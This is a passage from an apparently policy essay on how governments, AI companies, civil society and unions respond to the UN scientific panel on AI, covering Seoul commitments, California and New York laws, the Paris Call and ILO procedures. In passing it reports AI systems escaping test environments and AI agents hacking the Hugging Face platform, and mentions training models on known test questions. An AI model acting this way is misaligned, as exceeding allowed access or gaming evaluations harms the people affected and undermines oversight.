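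Supporters answer that a public refusal gives opponents something definite to attack. If a ministry says that independent testing would cost too much, a parliamentary committee can ask for the estimate, and a university can publish a lower one. If the ministry says nothing, its critics have to guess the reason. In 2019, Stark could criticise the government's plans within hours because the law required the government to put them in writing by a known date.

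Both sides are partly right, and the difference seems to lie mainly in what happens after the authority replies. In the American system, specialists judge each answer and keep the recommendation open until the work is done. The Climate Change Committee returns to the subject every year. Coroners have no such routine, and a reply that promises a review can go without follow-up for four years. Families and journalists sometimes notice, but they usually lack the time and technical knowledge to check hundreds of replies.

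A good record also has some value after a failure, because it helps assign responsibility. The Lakanal House correspondence helped a public inquiry establish what the government had known and promised before the Grenfell fire, but only after people had died in the tower.

A duty to respond is probably worth having, because responding takes little effort compared with the research it protects from being ignored. I expect most of the benefit to come from definite answers and a competent person checking them, and much less from the deadline alone. The evidence for this is a handful of cases in which the effect of the duty cannot be separated from the effects of public pressure, accidents or a change of government.

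Section 1135 requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer recommendations, but not the airlines, manufacturers and states that receive similar ones. Researchers could better test what this duty adds by comparing how quickly and how fully the two groups act on recommendations of similar cost. The result would be rough because the groups differ in other ways, such as a government department having to write rules where an airline can just change a procedure.

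### Nobody has to answer the UN Panel

Bengio sits on both the EU's panel and the UN's, but only the EU's can oblige an authority to answer. If 31 of its members suspect that a model poses a serious risk, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to act. The UN's panel can describe the same risk in a report and present it at the Global Dialogue, but no government has to reply, even if all 40 members agree.

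| System | Who must answer | Time limit | Reasons for refusing | Who publishes the answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee | The responsible minister | 15 October each year, but the minister can extend it | Not explicitly required | The government, by laying it before Parliament | No set penalty |
| US transport safety recommendations | The Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Required | The NTSB | The recommendation stays open as awaiting a response |
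| Coroners' reports | Whoever receives the report | 56 days, but the coroner can extend it | Required | The Chief Coroner | The recipient's name may appear on a public list |
| EU qualified alerts | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Not required | Nobody has to | No set consequence |
| UN Panel reports | Nobody | None | Not required | Nobody has to | Nothing |

The UN cannot simply copy a national law through which a parliament binds its ministers, because General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind member states. A UN duty to answer would therefore be a political commitment. If it covered every finding, the countries with the fewest staff would have the most difficulty replying to a 58-page report on seven subjects.

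A narrower duty to answer is more realistic. The older systems deal with questions that a specific person or body can answer, while most findings in the UN Panel's report are addressed to the world in general. The Panel could select perhaps five findings a year and say which kind of body each one concerns, such as finance ministries or national testing institutes. Like a coroner, it could describe the concern without prescribing a remedy. Governments could then reply, as the US Secretary of Transportation does, that they will act, act in part or not act, and give a date or a reason. Companies would need separate rules, and the law already requires some AI developers to disclose safety information. Somebody would also have to track the replies between meetings.

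A country can also act without waiting for the UN or an international agreement. Its parliament could require the minister responsible for AI to answer the Panel's annual report within 90 days and defend the answer before a committee. If a few countries with different views did this, their replies would show which disagreements are about evidence and which are about cost or values.

The time limit should be short. Northern Ireland's climate law gives a minister six months to reply. At the doubling rate that the UN Panel cited for the length of software tasks AI can complete, the minister could be answering a report about systems half as capable, by that measure, as the ones then in use. Two weeks is enough for a regulator to decide whether to open an investigation, but not for a government to consult several ministries and work out a budget. The American limit of 90 days seems about right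 for most findings, with a faster procedure for urgent ones.

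## Responses from AI companies

AI companies need to answer some of the UN Panel's findings themselves. A minister who has to answer the Panel usually cannot say what a company found when it tested its newest model, how often its systems have escaped from a test environment or what it plans to release next. The company knows these things and often also decides what to do about them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) calls the industry's information on AI capabilities and risks "unparalleled".

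Companies have responded to concerns about AI in several ways since 2023, but they have not yet responded to scientific findings in a structured format that lets readers compare the responses and outsiders check them.

### The Seoul pledge and what became of it

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

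At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more detailed promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

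The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public help to assess the risks, so a company that involves none of them could keep the promise by saying so.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

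The 12 frameworks are hard to compare because each company chose its own structure. METR reviewed them for common elements and found that eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and seven included plans to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though the pledge also allowed other kinds of threshold. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had already concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had not kept every part of the pledge.

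Bengio had written a scientific report for the Seoul summit, but the text of the pledge does not mention it or respond to any of its findings. Tech Monitor reported that he welcomed the pledge and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Anthropic's later experience supports him. In its first safety policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main reason was that the risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so Anthropic could do this without breaking the pledge. But a safety pledge has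 to withstand competitive pressure, and a voluntary one gives a company no protection against rivals that never signed or never followed through.

### Asking every company the same questions

In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. The OECD runs the framework through which companies report how they apply the code, and its standard questionnaire makes the companies easier to compare. In its written input to the Global Dialogue, the OECD counted 25 reports in the first round, in 2025.

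The OECD says that reporting has improved coordination between teams inside companies, clarified how they communicate about AI governance and helped them with clients and investors. These benefits to companies may well persuade more of them to take part, but they do not show that any government used the reports to make a decision. The reporting questions concern a code of conduct, so a company can answer them all without saying whether it accepts any scientific finding.

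The OECD was already finalising a shorter version of the framework when it wrote to the UN. It could use the space this frees to ask companies about three or four of the UN Panel's findings each year. For each one, a company would say whether its own data support the finding, what it will do and by when. This would take less work than setting up a new process, and companies that already report would need to write only another page or two.

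In its own questionnaire before the Geneva meeting, the UN asked organisations for up to 300 words on each of a series of questions, such as what would make the Dialogue a success and which voices were missing. None of the questions was about a scientific finding, and the Panel had not yet published its report. At the meeting, a company that got a turn to speak could reply to the Panel but did not have to, and a speech of a few minutes leaves little room to explain test results. Companies would have a better opportunity to respond if the UN sent the questionnaire again a month after each report, with questions about the findings.

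### Disclosures required by law

California made part of the Seoul pledge compulsory. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted by METR). The compliance requirement is the most important part, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law as well as a promise. But each company still chooses the thresholds in its framework, so a cautious company may take on stricter duties than a careless one.

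SB 53 also requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to do so, according to the news site The Paypers. These developers will also have to publish safety frameworks, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

Neither law requires a company to reply to a scientific panel. They help an assessment mainly by producing evidence that companies could previously keep to themselves. A panel could learn a lot from even a yearly count of incidents by type, if the states classified them the same way.

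Courts may also check what companies say. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely partly on the California law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines influence companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. They might have done so anyway, since several had revised their frameworks before. The institute also found that the new versions had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of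 who decides.

### Washington and Paris, autumn 2026

After the hacking incidents became public, companies signed two declarations within six weeks. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the first at the White House on 29 September. Each company would set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), a committee of the company's own board would then evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text allows for these steps to become law later.

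An outside audit is better than a company's own claims. But if only the board reads the audit, a scientific panel cannot use it, and the public has to trust the board to act on bad findings.

The second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and says that others can still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI.

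Who did not sign matters more than these differences. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. Google and Meta had signed the Washington declaration, which committed companies to internal controls and audits. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

Developers who signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves open who decides when it is appropriate. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A scientific panel could use the repository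 every year, because a standard format would make the companies' tests easier to compare. But the text sets no date for the repository and makes nobody responsible for designing the format.

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Published copies of the declaration also differ in whether they list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy do, but the Canadian copy does not.

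The Paris Call lists loss of control among the risks its signatories want to reduce. The UN Panel had published a brief on that subject two months earlier, and Bengio's organisation LawZero endorsed the declaration. Yet the text mentions earlier summits, the Hiroshima process and a Security Council meeting, but not the Panel or the *International AI Safety Report*. The signatories were probably responding to the same events as the scientists, but readers cannot tell which of the Panel's conclusions they accept.

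| Form of response | Does it answer a specific finding? | Can readers compare companies? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | With difficulty, because each framework has its own structure | Outside groups that read the frameworks |
| Hiroshima reports | No, they describe how a company applies a code of conduct | Yes, to the extent that companies answer the questions fully | Mainly readers of the reports |
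| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Partly, because the law sets the topics but companies set the thresholds | State authorities and possibly courts |
| Statements at the Global Dialogue | Only if the speaker chooses to | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | Not unless companies publish the audits | External auditors and the company's board |
| Paris Call | No | They could, if the standard format appears | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

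### Scoring companies on their promises

The most detailed attempt to measure whether companies keep such promises covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

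The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after the first group. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models.

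These scores are two years old and measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it got a zero. Some scores were also too generous. For example, companies that made no audio or images still got credit for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which raised the average. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no evidence of what the companies would have done without them.

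Many of the two scorers' disagreements came from vaguely worded commitments. One commitment was for companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what evidence would prove that a company had failed to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, addressed only to the companies they fit, with a public report six months later on what each company did. A scientific panel that wants replies it can check could follow this advice when it writes its findings.

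More recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in December 2025 with the help of an expert panel. The institute also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies. Three were about internal deployments, in which a company uses its own models before or without releasing them. Outsiders can rarely find this kind of information in public documents. The institute's campaigning is a reason to read its grades with some caution, but the survey has an advantage over every pledge described above because someone outside the industry chose the questions.

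### Keeping companies from shaping the findings they answer

Asking companies for more information also gives them more influence. A company might choose which test results a panel sees, comment on the draft and then publicly praise the finished report. If it shares ten reassuring results and leaves out the worrying one, the report may be misleading even though neither the company nor the panel has lied.

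In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN Panel, Morse and colleagues proposed that nobody with direct ties to industry or government should sit on the main committee of experts. Companies would instead have an industry advisory council, with members from large developers, small firms and businesses that use AI. The council would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the draft of the annual report. It could add footnotes to the report, but only if all its members agreed. A second council would do the same for civil society.

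The separation was partial. Each of the four working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties, and former company employees could join the main committee. This seems sensible, because excluding everyone who had ever worked for an AI company would rule out many of the people who understand the systems.

Regular meetings are the best part of the proposal. Morse and colleagues argue that companies may share more if they can expect a structured exchange at set intervals. The footnotes would probably be less useful. Requiring companies to agree unanimously on each footnote would prevent one company from filling the report with its own objections, but it would also let one company block a footnote that all the others wanted. Readers also could not tell which company had pushed for a footnote. A signed reply from each company, published next to the report, would be more informative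 and would leave the experts' text unchanged.

The council would also see drafts before the public does. This early access is useful for catching factual errors, but companies could also use it to press for milder wording. The panel could limit this pressure by publishing the companies' comments with its replies, as it could do for governments. It should also give civil society the same draft on the same day.

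Some data will have to stay secret. The Seoul signatories agreed that when they could not publish something, they should still share it with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A scientific panel that spans rival countries will find it hard to become a trusted actor. A national testing institute could instead receive the raw results and tell the panel whether the results support the company's public answer.

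Even an honest company spokesperson may not know everything. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, and the company ignored them. A reply from the policy department at that time might easily have described the security rules without mentioning the staff who thought the rules were failing. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would let authorities check whether a company's official answer matches what its engineers see.

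### The companies' case for voluntary and confidential exchange

Companies have some good reasons for preferring voluntary commitments. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) that some dangers could appear too quickly, and on too large a scale, for anyone to act in time once the harm was visible. Managing them takes new methods, and he described the companies' safety frameworks as still experimental. A law that fixed one method too early could force every company to use a bad test. Voluntary commitments can also apply in several countries at once, before each has passed a law.

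After the White House meeting in September, Mark Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this is a start." He may be right, but companies had also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

The argument from experimentation is stronger, but it holds only if companies report the results. Otherwise competitors cannot learn from a failed test, and governments do not know when a method is ready to become a rule. On the same panel as Meserole, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission said that trust depends on knowing whether companies carried out the measures they promised and how well those measures worked.

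The best argument for confidentiality is security. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone trying to steal them, and a full description of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. Confidentiality also protects companies' trade secrets from rivals. And it can help people speak more frankly, as in the health dialogues.

The American government took confidentiality much further in August 2026, when it decided not to publish a voluntary framework it had agreed with leading developers for reviewing their most capable models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public could not see which models the framework covers or what thresholds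 it uses, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

Security can justify hiding some test questions, since a developer who knew them in advance could train a model to pass. It is a much weaker reason for hiding which companies take part, which kinds of risk reviewers consider or what happens when a model fails. For example, a company could disclose, without helping an attacker, that it gave a testing institute its full results on cyberattacks in March, that the institute disputed one of them and that the company delayed the release by two weeks to fix the problem.

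## Responses from civil society and worker representatives

A courier may notice that a delivery app has cut her pay or blocked her account long before anyone at the company examines the software. Civil society groups and trade unions collect experiences like hers, which gives them evidence that companies and governments often lack. They can also say publicly that a company or ministry is wrong, which its own staff may be afraid to do.

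### What people outside government and industry know

The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) argues that excluded groups know about harms from specific corporate practices and should help find solutions. Speakers in Geneva gave examples of such knowledge. One was a UN Women survey of women who were human rights activists or journalists, almost a quarter of whom said they had experienced online violence involving AI. A company cannot measure such violence by testing a model before release. The figure does not apply to women in general, and people who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer such a survey.

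Outsiders can also check official claims. That week, Lawyers Hub, an African legal organisation, launched an index of AI strategies, laws and institutions in every African state. Yi Zeng, a professor in China, described testing language models on widely accepted ethical principles. The models gave good answers about 98% of the time when his team asked each question once, but only 58% of the time when it asked each question in 100 different ways. A company that published only the higher score would be misleading the public.

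Evidence from unions and campaigners has its own biases, because unions hear most from members with complaints and campaigners choose cases that support their campaign. But complaints can arrive years before published research, so they could help the UN Panel decide what to investigate. If unions in five countries report that the same scheduling software penalizes workers for taking sick leave, the problem is worth studying even if nobody yet knows how common it is.

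### Speaking about people and speaking for them

Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, co-chaired the session on human rights. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, she wanted to "speak for the gig workers who are managed by algorithms in Kenya". She may understand their situation very well, but she runs a legal organisation, not their union, so they cannot replace her if she misstates their views.

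Exchanges about AI need both invited individuals, who contribute knowledge and personal opinions, and representatives, who speak for the members that chose them. Those members expect a report afterwards and can choose someone else next time. A lawyer who has read 200 complaints may be the best person to give evidence about how an algorithm sets pay. But to find out whether workers would accept less privacy in return for more safety, governments need a representative who can consult the workers and defend the compromise to them.

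### How groups took part in the Global Dialogue

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue held regional, thematic and online consultations from January 2026 and accepted written submissions until 30 April. They received 1,532 submissions, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other type of group. The share from Asia and Africa is a good result for a field that rich countries usually dominate, although more than three quarters of the world's people live there.

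Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release that IT-Online published. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. These totals are a poor measure of how many people hold each view. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), whose member unions have well over 100 million members, sent a joint submission with three other organisations, which presumably counted the same as a submission from a single consultant.

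More than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended the meeting. According to the United Nations programme, they needed accreditation, and nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. This rule did not ensure that the organisations had members.

The segment for stakeholders came after the ministers' speeches on the first morning. Five people from the audience got three minutes each, and the United Nations transcript shows that they got the floor by raising their hands:

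- The head of a youth organisation said that many young people were increasingly sceptical of AI. She asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand, and counted perhaps 10 or 15.
- A speaker for the Global Cities Hub complained that local governments were missing from the discussion, although they use AI and live with the effects of data centres.
- A representative of a technology park in Kyrgyzstan presented an open-source speech model and invited others to join an alliance of small nations.
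- A business adviser described a brain study at a Swiss company and the governance framework she had developed.
- The last was the speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation who challenged the Panel on ownership.

Choosing speakers by raised hands is quick and avoids favouritism, but it rewards people who sit in the right place. Two of the five speakers also used part of their time to promote their own projects. The chair answered the complaint about local governments by saying that nobody had been excluded, but he did not say whether cities would get a formal role.

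A five-person round table followed, with Nigeria's digital minister, the head of the United Nations University, the founders of two AI companies, and Yi Zeng. The head of the United States Council for International Business, an employers' and business association, moderated it.

Stakeholders had more influence over the four thematic sessions, because a stakeholder co-chaired each one with a government. In its call for candidates, the United Nations asked for a "senior representative or equivalent" on the session's theme, but did not require candidates to have the support of any wider group. For the session on social and economic effects, the organisers paired Gabon's digital minister with a co-founder of Yellow.ai, a company whose software automates customer service. The transcript of the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* shows that the co-founder raised the question of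 a fair transition for workers, but a union of call-centre staff would have approached it from the perspective of people whose jobs such software automates.

### No recognised place for trade unions

Unions could take part in the Dialogue, but only in the same way as any other organisation. The UN's usual list of stakeholders names the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community, so a union has to count itself as civil society. Unlike most campaign groups, unions negotiate contracts and answer to paying members. No union representative spoke in the stakeholder segment on 6 July.

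The ITUC's joint submission came out in April. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises its requests, which include decent work standards, action on surveillance and algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work), and a role for workers and unions in decisions about AI.

A formal place would not be enough by itself, because governments can recognise a group and still hold the important discussions without it. The G20 group of large economies has long had an official labour group, the L20. Yet T20 South Africa's *Outcomes Statement* (2025), from a meeting of unions, researchers and policy institutes, says that labour perspectives remain "largely unrepresented" in the G20's work on AI and digitalisation.

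### What organisations wanted and what they got

Before the meeting, organisations wrote as much about how to run it as about AI. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted a focused agenda based on international human rights law. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked the UN to distinguish civil society from other "non-state stakeholders", because a small charity and a technology company do not have equal power. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the alliance also wanted openness about how the UN selects stakeholders, participation in more languages and funding for underrepresented groups.

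*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed explicit targets for balanced participation. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) recommended including the general public, which no organisation fully represents. Another submission, described in CADE's *Civil society submission calls for rights-based approach in global AI governance dialogue*, proposed a permanent advisory group of stakeholders, like the one that helps plan the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

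| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Consultations before the main meeting | The co-chairs held them in several regions and online |
| Human rights on the agenda | One of the four thematic sessions dealt with them |
| Money for underrepresented groups | Four donors supported some participants from developing countries |
| A permanent advisory group | The co-chairs and a UN secretariat ran the process |
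| Openness about how contributions are used | The UN published the submissions, but participants still could not see how they had shaped the result |

Three weeks after the meeting, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs for bringing in different groups, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to confirm speakers properly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also asked for help with visas and a way to contribute for people who could not attend or were not given a chance to speak.

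About 180 people met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, to discuss it. According to the Global Network Initiative, their working groups agreed that international AI governance had created places to talk but had not made clear how stakeholders' contributions shape the results. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue as only "partly open" to civil society. These assessments come mostly from organisations with enough staff to follow UN meetings, and people who could not get a visa or had never heard of the Dialogue might judge it more harshly.

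The five coalitions also came closer to answering the UN Panel than any of the 29 government statements on the first morning. In response to its warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality, they asked for a working group on authentic content with specific tasks before the 2027 meeting. Citing its doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible, they called for cooperation on tracing harms to design choices. Each request follows from a finding, so a government could accept or reject it. However, the coalitions replied voluntarily, and no government was required to answer them.

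### Unions and employers with votes

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given unions and employers a share in its decisions since 1919. Each of its 187 member states may send four voting delegates to the yearly conference, with two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. If a state sends a delegate for only one of the two non-government groups, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government gains little by sending only the side it prefers.

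The ILO's constitution requires governments to choose these delegates in agreement with the country's "most representative" organisations of employers and workers. Other delegates can challenge a choice before a credentials committee, and the conference can refuse to seat someone by a two-thirds vote.

The Permanent Court of International Justice gave its first advisory opinion, in 1922, on the meaning of "most representative". The largest Dutch union federation had objected when the government chose a worker delegate backed by three smaller federations, which together had more members. The court found the choice lawful, so governments could consider several organisations together instead of deferring to the largest.

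#### From a questionnaire to a treaty on platform work

The ILO has used this procedure to develop rules on platform work, a subject closely related to AI. Digital platforms use software to assign rides, deliveries and online tasks, and often to set pay or block workers. In 2023, the ILO's governing body, where employers and workers have seats alongside governments, put platform work on the agenda of the 2025 conference.

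The ILO's staff then wrote a report on law and practice in different countries and sent it out in early 2024 with a questionnaire on whether new rules should be binding and what they should cover. The ILO asks governments to consult the most representative employers' and workers' organisations before replying, to say which ones they consulted, and to give reasons for their answers. Unions and employers can also send their own replies.

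The Office compiled the replies question by question, added its comments and proposed conclusions for debate. A committee of governments, employers and workers discussed these in June 2025. According to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*, that year's conference decided to prepare a convention, which binds the countries that ratify it, and a recommendation, which gives guidance. The Office then drafted the texts and sent them out for comments before a second debate in June 2026.

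The ILO weights votes in such committees so that governments, employers and workers each have a third. Employers and workers can therefore outvote governments if they agree, though they often disagree on pay and employment status. *Victory! A Convention to protect platform workers has just been adopted!* (2026), by the campaign network INSPIR, describes two weeks of intense debate. The committee approved the convention on 11 June, and the full conference adopted it the next day by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

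The convention covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers. It applies to both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Employers hold a quarter of the seats at the conference and there were only eight votes against the final text, so very few employers opposed it outright, although others may have abstained or stayed away.

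The convention creates no obligations on platform work in countries that do not ratify it. But every member state must put it before its parliament, or whoever else can make the necessary laws, within a year or at most 18 months. The government may recommend against ratification. It must then report what it has done to the ILO and send copies of the report to the representative organisations of employers and workers, which can comment. Many governments miss the deadline for other conventions, and an ILO committee names the worst offenders.

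Unlike the UN's process for AI, this procedure connects the evidence to questions, reasoned replies, a public record and a later check. It is also much more prescriptive than the UN Panel's mandate allows, because the Office proposes the text of new rules as well as reviewing the evidence. It is unclear from one successful case how much the workers' votes contributed. Governments might have adopted similar rules without them, since several had already passed laws on platform work.

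### Standing advice at the OECD

Unions and businesses have a permanent place at the OECD but no votes. The Trade Union Advisory Committee was set up in 1948 to give unions a voice in the Marshall Plan, and Business at OECD followed in 1962. National union federations and business associations belong to these bodies and choose their representatives, who attend many committee meetings and comment on drafts. Civil society and internet engineers have similar advisory bodies for digital policy.

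The arrangement would be easier for the UN to copy than the ILO's, because governments would keep all the votes. Permanent advisers also learn how the institution works and remember what governments said the year before, which a speaker given three minutes cannot do. However, governments can listen to the advisers without changing anything.

Business already has a role of this kind in the Dialogue. The head of Business at OECD's American member association moderated the Geneva round table. A union federation could have supplied a co-moderator.

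### Rules for choosing speakers

The UN already has a suitable system in another field. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments recognised nine "major groups" in sustainable development:

- women
- children and young people
- Indigenous Peoples
- non-governmental organisations
- local authorities
- workers and trade unions
- business and industry
- scientists and engineers
- farmers

The list includes every group that speakers or coalitions said was missing or underrepresented in Geneva: young people, cities, women and Indigenous Peoples. It also gives unions their own place. The major groups largely organise themselves and choose their own speakers, so UN officials have less opportunity to pick only agreeable ones.

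The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could adapt this list without changing resolution 79/325. They might add people with disabilities, and workers who label data or moderate content for AI companies. Each group would need to publish how it picks its speakers and rotate them, because a few well-funded organisations from rich countries can dominate a group as easily as they can dominate a plenary. For questions about work, the co-chairs could use the ILO's test and ask union federations to agree on a speaker.

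Speakers also need time to consult their members. A union official given two days' notice of a panel can only offer a personal view.

### Money, early access and replies

For the first Dialogue, two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry paid for or otherwise supported some participants from developing countries. The UN secretariat chose the recipients, so donors could not fund only people they favoured. But the contributions are voluntary, so the number of funded places can change every year. Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues had told the UN in March that the design of the Dialogue must allow for civil society's limited funds. Online speaking slots would help, especially for people who cannot get a visa, but online speakers would still miss the private conversations in the corridors.

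Groups also need the Panel's findings before they write their submissions. A second questionnaire after each report would help unions and campaigners respond, as well as companies.

Like governments, civil society groups and worker representatives could help the Panel decide what to study. Kate Kallot, whose company Amini builds public AI systems in Barbados, said in Geneva that local communities should help define a problem before anyone writes code. Her company has a commercial interest in such projects, but her point also holds for assessments.

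The UN says that inclusion means people can see their contributions reflected in the outcome, which requires a reply. Answering each of the 1,532 submissions would take one official about 13 weeks of full-time work, at 20 minutes each. Grouping similar arguments would be much faster, and the ILO's Office already does roughly this when it comments on replies question by question. American regulators must also respond to significant public comments before they issue a final rule. The UN could publish one table showing each main argument, who made it, and whether the co-chairs or the Panel accepted it and why.

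### Too many voices, or too few people behind them?

The Dialogue is not a negotiation, so the concern some governments may have that more participants would make it harder to reach agreement does not really apply. But more speakers take more time. If each of the 1,000 organisations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the statements would have lasted 50 hours. Groups can reduce this problem by choosing joint speakers, though they may have to leave out minority views.

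The objection is more serious at the ILO, where the platform convention took about three years from the decision to put it on the agenda. Much of that time went into the questionnaire and the year between the two debates, which would have been necessary even if only governments had voted. The long consultation may have helped produce the large majority. Three years is still too long for an urgent warning about a new AI model. A standing group of representatives could comment on such warnings within days, while governments use the full procedure for slower-moving questions, such as how to protect workers whose pay is set by software.

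The other objection is that many organisations represent very few people. This is often true of campaign groups and can be true of unions. In rich countries as a whole, fewer than one employee in five belongs to a union, and self-employed platform workers are especially hard to organise. A worker delegate at the ILO may have been elected mainly by people with permanent jobs.

Good evidence deserves attention even when it comes from a small organisation. Three people who document a faulty benefits system may know more about it than a federation with three million members. Size matters when an organisation claims that a whole population supports its position. Aneja and Gupta also point out that putting officials, executives and campaigners in the same room does not remove the differences in power between them, so membership cannot be the only basis for allocating influence.

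The UN could ask every organisation, including business associations, to state at the top of its submission how many members it has, who funds it, and whom it consulted before writing. A group with no members could say so and let readers judge its evidence.

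## From the exchange to a recorded decision

The first Global Dialogue ended on 7 July 2026, and its co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. Until then, people had to read governments' statements on the UN's website or the session transcripts to find out what governments had said in Geneva. None of these documents records a decision, because the meeting made none. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have a harder task because they must get governments to agree on something.

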